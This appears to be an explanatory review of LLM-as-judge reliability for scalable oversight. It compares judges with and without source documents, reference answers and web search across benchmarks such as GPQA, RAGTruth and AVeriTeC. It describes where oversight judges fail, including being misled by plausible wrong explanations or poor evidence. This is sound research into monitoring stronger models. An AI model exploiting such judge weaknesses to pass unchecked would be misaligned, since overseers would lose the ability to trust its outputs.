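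In those experiments each model checked its own answers. Zeng and colleagues also ran a side test with a weaker judge. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for long searches, answered 43% of the BrowseComp sample correctly in a single attempt, compared with 19% for GLM-4.5. But Tongyi was poor at checking, so GLM-4.5 checked 16 of Tongyi's attempts at each question, and the weighted vote reached 69%. Some of the 26-point gain comes from having 16 attempts to choose from. Still, scalable oversight needs results like this, in which a judge helps a system much better than itself at the task. If GLM-4.5 could judge only by finding the answer itself, then under the hidden-solver formula its AUC would be at most about 0.60.

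This works because the question itself lists the conditions, and a judge can look up each one separately. *FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly splits the question into conditions, much as SAFE splits an answer into claims, and scores each candidate by the share of conditions that the evidence supports. Judging its own candidates this way raised GPT-5-mini's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16. With 12 attempts it had already passed GPT-5, a stronger model from the same family.

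Accuracy depended heavily on how missing evidence was treated. With four attempts per question, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 60.5% when only supported conditions counted in a candidate's favour. It fell to 50.5% when conditions with no evidence either way also counted, eliminating nearly all the benefit of checking. Wrong candidates are often obscure, with little written about them online, so a judge that accepts whatever it can't refute will accept many of them.

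Even a perfect set of checks can't show that an answer is the only one that fits. *FINEVERIFY* found ten benchmark errors in 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and some of these errors involved questions with several fully supported answers.

How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one also depends on the task. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, K2 needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it. On another search benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, finding and checking were so close in difficulty that Zeng and colleagues didn't use a judge. They note that checking is harder for some tasks. Writing a program can be fairly easy, while proving that it has no security holes may take a full audit.

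Mathematics lies between these extremes. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems one step at a time. Each model's judgments matched those of human annotators on a larger share of steps than the share it had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models must have caught some of their own errors. But a solution can be wrong even if every written step looks correct, for instance because it leaves out a case.

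Checking also requires the judge to understand what it reads. Zeng and colleagues' search tool included a second model that read the pages, picked out what was relevant and sometimes followed further links. When they replaced K2 as the reader with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.5, the model using the tool, made a similar number of searches, but its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 19% to 12%. BrowseComp tests finding answers rather than judging them, though a judge would use the same tool. SAGE's errors are consistent with this result, since the most common one was bad reasoning from accurate evidence.

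### When someone supplies the answer

The most helpful document a judge can have is a correct reference answer. In the formula, *p* and the AUC both become 1, for any number of options. The judge then only has to recognise whether the model's answer agrees with the reference.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) shows how much a reference answer can help simple judges. It tests 14 decision models, which read a text and return a probability for each possible verdict without writing out any reasoning. In one test, JudgeBench, the judge has to pick the correct one of two answers from a GPT model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per question, so the decision models only had to say whether each response agreed with it.

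| Judge | JudgeBench, no reference | JudgeBench, with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 66.6% | 88.0% |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 70.0% | 91.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| d1-ultra | 84.6% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | – |

With the reference, 11 of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it judged the pairs itself. The gap between the weakest and the strongest decision model shrank from 18 points to about 11.

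The small judges had probably been lacking mainly reasoning. Subramanian compared Kev-4B with Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model of the same size. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, with no reference or document. The reference let Kev-4B skip that reasoning because GPT-5.6 had already done it. Kev-4B was also faster, taking a median of 0.7 seconds per judgment without a reference, compared with 117 seconds for Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning.

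The benefit was smaller for code. Kev-4B with a reference got 79% of the coding pairs right, compared with 86% to 93% on the other three parts of JudgeBench. Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning without a reference, got 98% of the coding pairs right. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a short reference gives the judge little to match, and following the code or running it is a better test.

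References can make judges less accurate when a question has many acceptable answers. RewardBench 2 asks the judge to choose the best of four responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the part about following precise instructions, Kev-4B chose correctly 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. On the part that tests whether a response stays on topic, it scored 70% with a reference and 93% when asked only to pick the best response. Across the whole benchmark, 11 of the 14 models did worse with a reference than with the checklist.

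In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that judges struggle on questions they can't answer themselves, even if their overall agreement with people looks high. The quality of the reference also matters. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more often than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

A reference therefore lets a weak judge use someone else's ability to solve the problem, which is useful when that ability is scarce or expensive. In one of Subramanian's tests, the judge had to rank 16 responses to the same question. Getting one reference from GPT-5.6 and 16 comparisons from the decision model Jev cost about half a cent per question, while having GPT-5.6 judge every response cost about eight cents. But a reliable reference is hard to get when nobody can match the model being overseen, as the specialists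 who tested Astra discovered.

### GPQA: the whole web and 35 minutes

Someone who oversees a stronger model will often have a search engine but no reference answer. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) gives some idea of how well a capable person does in that position. David Rein and colleagues published this set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions. Other specialists in the same field then tried to answer them, as did skilled people from outside the field with unrestricted web access.

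*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts got 34% right, where guessing would have given 25%. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%. Lack of effort doesn't explain the non-experts' result. According to a post by one of the benchmark's makers on an NYU website, they could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

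The experts' 65% score understates their ability. It covers every question the team collected, before it removed any. The team found from the experts' comments that they had recognised their own mistake in a quarter of their disagreements with the question writer. Counting those cases as agreement raises the score to 74%. The remaining disagreements could be further mistakes by the experts or flaws in the questions, so up to 26% of the original collection may have been faulty.

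On GPQA, non-experts with web access still scored at least 31 points below experts. They could look up nearly any published fact, so they probably lacked the skill to reason about the subject or the background to understand the pages they found. GPQA doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how much web access helped, because it compares experts with non-experts rather than the same people with and without a search engine.

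AI models have since passed both groups. GPQA's best-known subset, Diamond, has 198 questions that the experts could answer and most non-experts could not. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the benchmark came out. GPT-6 Astra now scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". Artificial Analysis lists the experts' 65% and the non-experts' 34% next to the Diamond scores, but those figures are for the larger collection. The gap between the two groups would be wider on Diamond, because the team chose questions that separate them.

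The benchmark is no longer much use for ranking the best models, but we can still use it to learn about the people who might oversee them. Suppose a non-expert who solves 34% of such questions with web access judges 1,000 answers from a model that is right 96% of the time. If they accept only answers that match their own, and their errors are independent of the model's, the formula gives an AUC of 0.56. They would catch 31 of the 40 wrong answers but also reject 634 of the 960 right ones, so fewer than one in 20 of their rejections would be justified. Of the answers they accepted, 97.4% would be right, barely more than the 96% they would get by accepting everything.

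A real overseer would see the model's explanation as well as its answer. The explanation might let a non-expert check steps they could never have found alone, but it might also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides material for testing this. It asked specialists to write wrong solutions to the Diamond questions that could plausibly convince a non-expert, even one with time to look up the formulas online and a calculator to check the arithmetic. *DeepFact* (2026) found that even PhD-level specialists were unreliable at checking claims in long research reports.

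## Does seeing the source help more than using a better judge?

A team that doubts its judge can switch to a more capable model or show its current judge the source. The team can't switch if the model under review is already the most capable one available, so it matters how much seeing the source helps without a better judge.

Kumar and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They gave the same items to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, once with the source and once without. Opus is the most capable of these judges and costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini. For each judge, the two prompts differed only in the block of text that held the source.

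### Three judges on two tests

The first test used LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). Each item pairs a claim with a document, and human annotators labelled whether the document supports the claim. Most of the claims come from summarisation systems, language models and AI search engines. Kumar and colleagues used 1,100 claims, half of them supported.

The judges' balanced accuracies ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the document beat the best judge without it by about 0.19. Gemini, the cheapest, rose from 0.575 to 0.795, the top of the range. It wrongly flagged 43% of the supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Those figures imply that it caught about 58% of the unsupported claims without the document and 74% with it.

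The second test used 300 RAGTruth answers, 250 of which contained errors. The judges had to quote the faulty text, and Kumar and colleagues compared the quotations character by character with the text that annotators had marked as faulty. The F1 score combines the share of marked text that the judge quoted with the share of quoted text that was marked.

| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source | Gain |
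|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 | 0.143 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 | 0.194 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 0.259 |

On this test, Opus without the source scored well below Gemini with it. Using a better judge helped mostly when the judge could see the source. Replacing Gemini with Opus added only 0.024 when neither had the source and 0.140 when both did, which is about as much as Gemini gained from seeing the source. LLM-AggreFact doesn't show the same pattern, since the three judges scored within 0.02 of one another with the document.

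The judges without the source saw only the answer, not the question, but this made little difference. When Kumar and colleagues added the question, the F1 scores changed by less than 0.02.

How much the source seems to help depends on what counts as finding an error. In a larger sample of 400 answers with 562 marked errors, Kumar and colleagues had a small language model decide whether each complaint identified the marked error. By this measure, Gemini found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. When any quotation that overlapped a marked error counted, it found 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, Gemini had quoted so much of each answer that some overlap was almost certain. In error-free answers, the three judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text as wrong without the source and 25% to 57% with it.

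The same problem appears in FRANK, a dataset of news summaries. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769 because it flagged far fewer correct sentences, even though it caught slightly fewer errors. False flags do harm when someone acts on them. In two of three tasks, models that revised their work in response to criticism from a judge without the necessary material made it worse.

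The study deserves some caution. Its authors work for a company, Hosho, and wrote down 83 testable predictions with numerical thresholds before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their thresholds, although 50 results went in the predicted direction. The team kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify when it wrote them. Most of the misses were finer quantitative predictions derived from the team's theory. The comparisons between judges on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth met their thresholds and used labels that other people had already published.

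### What skill can't recover

In the second-floor case, a judge that saw only the answer had to give the same verdict for both possible sources, so it was bound to be wrong about one of them. More generally, a judge can't get more information about the source from its input than the input contains, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality.

Kumar and colleagues also draw on W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves. Ashby showed that a regulator that senses only its errors can never work perfectly. A thermostat that senses only the room's temperature can't turn on the heating until the room has cooled a little, while one that also senses the weather could act sooner. In this analogy, a judge that sees only the output is like the thermostat that senses only the room's temperature.

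The principle rules out certainty, but a judge can still make good guesses. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that an answer *y* is acceptable, taken over all the sources it might have come from. Without the source, a judge does best by giving the more likely verdict, which is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. Its accuracy can therefore be at most

*A* = E[max(*q*(*y*), 1 − *q*(*y*))],

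where E means the average over all answers. If every answer is a toss-up, *A* is 0.5. If half are toss-ups and a knowledgeable reader can be 80% sure about the rest, *A* is 0.65. A better judge can get closer to *A*, but only more information can raise it.

A judge that can't see the source can still use its own knowledge to guess whether the source supports a claim. A claim that a second floor costs $3 is probably unsupported, whichever passages the assistant had, because hardly any passage on building costs would give that price. With equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so Opus's score of 0.587 means that *A* on LLM-AggreFact is at least about 0.59. Without the document, the three judges scored within 0.022 of one another. They may have been near the limit, though Kumar and colleagues treat the closeness as a plateau among three judges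 rather than proof of a bound. Some evidence suggests that a more skilled judge does better even without the source. When the small model decided which complaints counted, Opus found 79% of the marked RAGTruth errors without the source, while Gemini found 61% without it and 92% with it.

A judge's knowledge can also mislead it. HaluEval is a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones. On its short questions, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 0.790 when it saw only the answer to 0.645 when it also saw the question. The share of correct answers it flagged rose from 20% to 54%. Kumar and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that seeing the question led the judge to recall its own answer and reject any that differed. They can't confirm this, because the wording of the two prompts also differed in other ways.

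If missing information is the problem, the source should help most with errors that can't be seen in the text alone. Before scoring the results, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for them lies. Showing the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the text, and lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside. The drop came partly from translation, where showing the judge the English original lowered the share of errors found by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the original made the judge focus on meaning and miss mistakes in the translated text. The pattern across error types is weaker without these two language pairs.

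They also tried to strengthen the judge without giving it the source, by adding a tool that looked for contradictions within the answer. False positives fell from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors found fell from 65% to 30%. Most of the answers were internally consistent but contradicted their source.

### Which material helps, and how much

A judge needs only the parts of a source that could change the verdict. If an answer is only about building costs, the judge can do without a paragraph on planning permission. The judge also doesn't have to tell two sources apart if every possible answer would deserve the same verdict under both.

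Kumar and colleagues tested this by swapping the source for other material. In one test, they gave Gemini the passages from a different RAGTruth item, of similar length and from the same task. The share of errors it found rose from 61% to 76%, but false positives also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Gemini was just flagging more text, and some of the extra flags happened to land on errors. With the right passages, it found 92% of the errors and had only 7.5 false positives per error-free answer.

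Many evaluation teams already have a reference answer for each item, which they could give the judge instead of the source or along with it. The effect of doing this depended on the task.

| What Gemini saw besides the output | Balanced accuracy, news summaries (FRANK) | Balanced accuracy, short questions (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
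| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

The reference summary is only one of many acceptable summaries of an article. If a faithful sentence mentions something that the reference left out, a judge that relies on the reference will call it unsupported. Gemini flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had the reference summary. Comparing two short summaries may be easier than finding the right place in an article, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

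Each HaluEval question had only one correct answer, and the judge did better with the reference answer than with the supporting passage. Some of that advantage is automatic, since a correct answer often repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the invented answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%). Three runs on each dataset gave nearly the same results, but each finding rests on one dataset and one judge.

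Kumar and colleagues then tried shortening the source. For each claim in 166 RAGTruth answers, they kept only the three source sentences closest to it, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the errors with this excerpt and 92.7% with the full source, so it kept about 98% of its recall. False positives rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result missed the threshold the team had set.

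The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge found 87% of the errors even when those sentences were removed from the source. A judge tends to flag statements it can't find support for, and this counts as a success when the statement is wrong. The sentences matter more for avoiding false positives, which nearly tripled without them.

An excerpt this short would save a human overseer a lot of reading, but someone has to choose it. The method worked on everyday questions with three passages each, where one or two nearby sentences are usually enough to check a claim. On the question about Acme's founder, it might well leave out the sentence that places Alder in France.

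Including irrelevant material did less harm than omitting relevant material. When Kumar and colleagues hid the right passages among ten irrelevant documents, the share of errors found fell from 92% to 87%. Asking the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for each complaint reduced false positives from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, with almost no loss of recall. Asking it to restate the source before judging lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665 on HaluEval's summaries of long documents. Seeing the full document had hardly helped on these summaries to begin with, since the judge scored 0.689 without it.

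### When the judge may already know the facts

An overseer's questions are often about public facts, and a more capable judge may already know many of the facts that a weaker judge would have to search for.

The experiments by Findeis and colleagues show this overlap. They had GPT-4o-mini write two long factual answers to each of 100 prompts. They then inserted one to three errors into one answer of each pair, changing details such as names, numbers and dates, and asked judges to pick the better answer. The judges worked either alone or inside the tool-using agent, which mostly used web search to check the facts in these answers.

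Two of the judges ran on GPT-4o but used different prompts and different methods for extracting the verdict. One prompt asked only which answer was better. The other, from an evaluation called ArenaHard, gave detailed instructions and told the judge to write its own answer first.

| Judge and task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, long factual answers | 63% | 81% |
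| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, long factual answers | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, RewardMATH | 75% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, RewardMATH | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt, competition programming | 38% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, competition programming | 31% | 71% |

On the factual answers, the better prompt added 15 points without any search. Search raised GPT-4o with the simple prompt from 63% to 81%, but added only 2 points with the better prompt, or about two of the 100 pairs. The answers in one pair differ on whether the Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight storeys or nine. GPT-4o probably has that fact in memory, and writing its own answer first may be enough for it to recall the fact. If so, the 18-point gain overstates what search adds, because changing the prompt could have achieved most of it.

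Three human annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and chose correctly in 77% of the rest. They were not experts, so the result is weak evidence of how a specialist with a search engine would do.

Results were mixed on mathematics, where the agent could run code to check calculations. On RewardMATH, which pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to each of 483 problems, both GPT-4o judges reached about 93% with tools. Findeis and colleagues also built a harder set from 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed. Each pair contained the correct solution and GPT-4o's own wrong one, so a GPT-4o judge that solved the problem and compared answers would tend to choose the wrong solution. The tool-using judges scored about 56% on this set, and the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools scored higher than all of them.

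Running code helped most on competition programming, where judges chose between a working solution and one by GPT-4 that failed its tests. Without tools, they picked the working solution only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, possibly because they preferred code written in the style of a language model. With tools, they picked the working solution about 70% of the time. On a set of simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suggest that running code added noise to verdicts that had little room to improve.

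Giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter, without the agent's instructions on when and how to use them, didn't noticeably improve its judgments either. They also tried Themis, the reward model that learned to call tools, but couldn't get it above 49.5% on their data, where guessing gives 50%. They note that a mistake in their set-up could be responsible, and that Themis expects test cases for code, which their data didn't include.

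### When the evidence has to be found

Kumar and colleagues gave their judges exactly the material that the annotators had used to decide what was correct. RAGTruth measures whether an answer is faithful to the passages, not whether it is true, so a judge without the passages could lose points for approving a true statement that they didn't support. But when an overseer wants to know whether an answer is true, the judge's own knowledge helps, and nobody has supplied a document that settles the question.

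Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges in a setting closer to this section's question. They used 755 questions about research on perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet some condition, and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B, with different retrieval methods, wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models then judged the answers under three conditions. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the paper's reported error rates.

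| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved passages | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Here Opus without the passages did better than the small models with them. The passages helped the small models somewhat but didn't help Opus. Even with the passages, the small models judged only 68% and 71% of answers correctly, while a judge that rejected every answer would have been right on 80%.

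The passages were relevant but usually couldn't settle the question. Each judge saw at most eight, which isn't enough to establish a median across hundreds of papers. Questions about a single paper were also difficult, and Opus accepted 35% of the wrong answers to these without passages and 30% with them. A solar-cell paper may report its best device alongside control cells and earlier versions, and an excerpt containing an efficiency of 16.5% may not make clear which device it belongs to.

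Evidence helped more when it was more specific. One of the six systems could query the database, and for its answers the judges also saw the queries and their results. This reduced the share of wrong answers that Opus accepted from 47% to 26%. Opus could notice, for example, that a query had calculated a mean when the question asked for a median. When given the answer key, Opus accepted fewer than 1% of the wrong answers.

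Something besides checking the answers probably contributed to Opus's score of 0.79 without evidence. The system with database access was right 53% of the time and the one with no retrieval 4%, so a judge that recognised each system's style could do well by trusting the first and doubting the second. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, Opus agreed with the correct verdicts no more often than chance.

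These results agree with those of Kumar and colleagues if the answer key is treated as equivalent to their source. In both studies, seeing material that settled the question helped every judge, and it helped more than using a better model as the judge. Retrieval is meant to find such material, but the passages it returns can be relevant and true without settling the question.

### Judges weaker than the writer

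Most of these experiments, including those on RAGTruth and on the long factual answers, used judges at least as capable as the models they judged. Opus 5.5, for example, is far stronger than Qwen3-14B. Scalable oversight depends on whether a judge that reads less well than the model it judges can also make good use of a source.

In the solar-cell test, Qwen3-8B judged answers from a larger model of the same family and gained 0.05 from the passages. The gap between the judge and the model it judged was wider in the programming test by Findeis and colleagues, where GPT-3.5-Turbo had to recognise faulty code by the stronger GPT-4. Running the code raised the judge's accuracy from 31% to 71%. However, running a program gives unusually decisive evidence, which the judge can use without interpreting a document.

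Krumdick and colleagues had judges grade six models' answers to finance, mathematics and reasoning questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the judges, answered 46% of the finance questions correctly itself, while GPT-4o, which was both a judge and one of the models being judged, answered 68%. Without a reference answer, Qwen's agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.25 and GPT-4o's was 0.48. With a reference answer written by a person, Qwen's agreement was 0.63, well above GPT-4o's without one. GPT-4o's was 0.68 with the reference, so the gap between the two judges narrowed from 0.23 to 0.05.

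The gain for GPT-4o came largely from questions it couldn't answer. On those, a human reference raised its kappa from 0.21 to 0.67, compared with a rise from 0.46 to 0.59 on questions it had answered correctly. As with the factual answers on Pisa and similar subjects, evidence adds most when the judge doesn't know the answer. The references have to be correct, though. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of them to be wrong or inconsistent.

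Kumar and colleagues found that evidence gave a similar advantage when models had to answer questions instead of judging answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% of 500 HaluEval questions correctly from memory and 93% with the supporting passage. Claude Haiku 4.5, the stronger model, answered 45% correctly from memory. Under the hidden-solver formula for free-text answers, the passage would raise the limit on Llama's AUC as a judge from 0.66 to 0.96. Llama answered only 20% correctly when given the passage for a different question, so the choice of passage affected accuracy more than the choice of model did.

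Even very small models can check faithfulness if they have the source and suitable training. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on the human annotations in RAGTruth, and it detected errors about as well as a prompted GPT-4, in a collection that includes GPT-4's own answers. The checker in *MiniCheck* has only 770 million parameters and matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at about one four-hundredth of the cost. But its training data came partly from that stronger model. GPT-4 wrote documents in which two sentences together supported a fact, then versions with one of those sentences missing, and the checker had to learn to tell them apart.

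Without such training, a small model may misread a source it has been given. Kumar and colleagues built a judge from a model that only estimates whether one statement follows from another, and linked each claim to the source sentences that might support it. On RAGTruth, the judge found 93% of the errors, slightly more than Gemini with the same passages, and had fewer false positives. On LLM-AggreFact, its balanced accuracy was 0.621, not far above the 0.587 Opus achieved without the document. On HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the false summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, because it treated almost any paraphrase as unsupported.

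## What happens when the search finds the wrong evidence?

In the solar-cell test, the judges' passages were true and on topic but usually couldn't settle the question. Searches often end this way without anyone trying to deceive the judge. The right page may be missing from the collection, or it may use different words from the query. In an earlier test, a judge given the passages for a different question flagged more correct statements as errors. Ordinary search results can harm a judge's performance more than those mismatched passages did, and can leave it worse than if the judge had seen no evidence.

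### A strong judge with weak search results

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to check the same claims under three conditions, using the same prompt. Opus saw the claim alone, the claim with three passages from a simple keyword search, or the claim with the evidence that human annotators had recorded. Some claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of political and social-media claims that fact-checking websites had investigated. The others came from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media claims about the climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts. The claims came from people, so Opus wasn't overseeing another model.

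| What Opus saw | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Claim and keyword search results | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Claim and annotated evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, Opus got 51 claims right on its own and only 24 with the search results. The differences on ClimateCheck were small. Compared with working on its own, Opus got five fewer claims right with the search results and one more with the annotated evidence.

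The search method was weak. In the team's larger test, the first five search results contained 13% of the relevant evidence on AVeriTeC and 8% on ClimateCheck. One ClimateCheck post, which began "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", shared no words with the abstract that supported it, and the search returned a document about sea-surface temperature instead. The experiment therefore shows how poor evidence can affect a capable judge, and a good search engine might well have done much better.

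The claim-only score may also overstate Opus's ability to judge claims. Fact-checkers had published verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims by 2023, so Opus could have read some of them in training. Most of the claims are also false, and a judge that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66% on a separate sample of 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used. The wording can also hint at the verdict. A simple classifier that saw only the claims beat random guessing by 14 points of macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible verdicts) on AVeriTeC and 27 on ClimateCheck. None of this would help an overseer much in judging a new claim from a stronger model.

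However, the 38.1% score may overstate the harm from the search results. A judge on AVeriTeC can answer that there isn't enough evidence, but this counts as an error if the annotators reached a verdict, even when the three passages the judge saw were irrelevant. Usmanova and colleagues don't report how often Opus gave this answer. But Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, scored 52.6% with a similar keyword search on a larger set of AVeriTeC claims, and it is unlikely to have understood its passages better than Opus did. Opus may have been more willing to say that the passages didn't settle the claim, which is a much less serious failure for an overseer than a confident wrong verdict.

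### How good does the search have to be?

A simple rule gives the point at which searching starts to pay. Let *C* be the judge's closed-book accuracy, *G* its accuracy with good evidence and *B* its accuracy with bad evidence. If a share *s* of evidence packets are good, the judge's accuracy with search is

*sG* + (1 − *s*)*B*.

This is higher than *C* only if

*s* > (*C* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*).

Opus scores 81.0% on AVeriTeC without an evidence packet and 87.3% with a good one. If a bad packet lowers its accuracy to 38.1%, retrieval breaks even when (81.0 − 38.1) / (87.3 − 38.1), or about 87%, of packets are good. The search therefore has to find about seven good packets for every bad one, because a good packet adds 6 points and a bad one subtracts 43.

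This is only an illustration, based on 63 claims. Some of the packets behind the 38.1% were presumably good, so accuracy with purely bad evidence would be lower. If one in eight was good, *B* would be about 31% and the break-even share 89%. The ClimateCheck figures give a break-even share of 83%, but it would have been 100% if Opus had got one fewer claim right with the annotated evidence. The rule also assumes that the judge's memory is equally good whether or not the search succeeds. In practice, well-documented facts are easier both to find and to remember, which reduces both the gain from a successful search and the loss from a failed one.

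The break-even share depends heavily on how much the judge already knows. If Opus had scored 60% on its own and the other figures had stayed the same, the share would have been 45%. A judge that scores below *B* on its own gains from any search. In the same study, keyword search on AVeriTeC raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 31.0% to 52.6% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 64.0% to 70.8%. On ClimateCheck, where the search was worse, it lowered their scores from 52.6% to 28.2% and from 53.9% to 34.5%, respectively.

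Search can also help weaker judges of a stronger model overall. Badshah and colleagues had four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters check answers by Llama-3.1-70B to questions from four general-knowledge sets. Without search, the judges gave the correct verdict 60% to 78% of the time. Adding three Google results raised every judge's accuracy on every set, by 3 to 16 points. The gains were largest on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. These questions have short factual answers that Google is good at finding, so the share of good packets was probably high.

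In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) found that retrieved abstracts made specialist classifiers worse at judging medical claims, although reference evidence made them better. They tested judges on 1,752 biomedical and health claims with no evidence, with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, and with reference evidence. The specialist classifiers had a macro-F1 of 0.547 from the claim alone, 0.386 with the retrieved abstracts, and 0.692 with the reference evidence. General language models started much lower, at 0.331, and scored 0.343 with the retrieved abstracts and 0.648 with the reference evidence.

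The abstracts helped most with claims drawn from research papers. They often distracted the judges on public-health claims, where the evidence was more likely to be in a news report or policy document. When the original paper was known, it appeared in the first ten results only 22% of the time. Legal claims pose a similar problem. In *CaseFacts* (2026), web search left a model's verdicts about as accurate as before and made it slightly worse at naming the relevant court cases, partly because the search returned only loosely related cases.

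### Irrelevant pages matter less if the right one is there

A bad packet can contain distracting material, lack the deciding passage, or both. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of distracting material in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, while keeping the deciding passage in the packet. Their 1,738 claims came from answers that 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. The judges were GPT-5.1, Sonnet 5 and four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The open models were probably weaker than some of the models they judged.

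When the prompt stated the date of the evidence, the judges' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.59 from memory, 0.52 to 0.71 with excerpts from up to ten web pages, and 0.67 to 0.78 with only the passage the annotators had relied on. Every judge did better with the excerpts than from memory.

The small judges had more trouble finding the right passage among the pages. Compared with seeing the passage alone, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 lost 0.05 to 0.07, while three of the four small models lost 0.12 to 0.16. A weaker overseer may need a more selective search than a strong one. However, an ordinary search may not return the deciding passage at all.

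### Following the evidence from the store to the verdict

An accuracy score can't show whether the search missed the evidence or the judge misused it, so Pavlíček and colleagues traced the annotated evidence for 293 claims through each step of their system. The judge was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. The claims came from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based datasets (FEVER and FEVER 2.0).

The experiment tested the same claims in two runs. The first used small stores built from the annotated evidence, where almost any search would succeed. The second used all of Wikipedia for the FEVER claims and a large archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. With one search per claim, switching to the larger sources lowered accuracy by the 17 to 19 points already mentioned on the Wikipedia sets and by 29 points on AVeriTeC, from 65% to 36%.

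For the 228 claims with annotated evidence, the team could see how far that evidence had got each time the system was wrong.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was missing from the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search didn't find it | 0 | 28 |
| The selector left some of it out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| All of it reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
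| The system failed to produce a usable result | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

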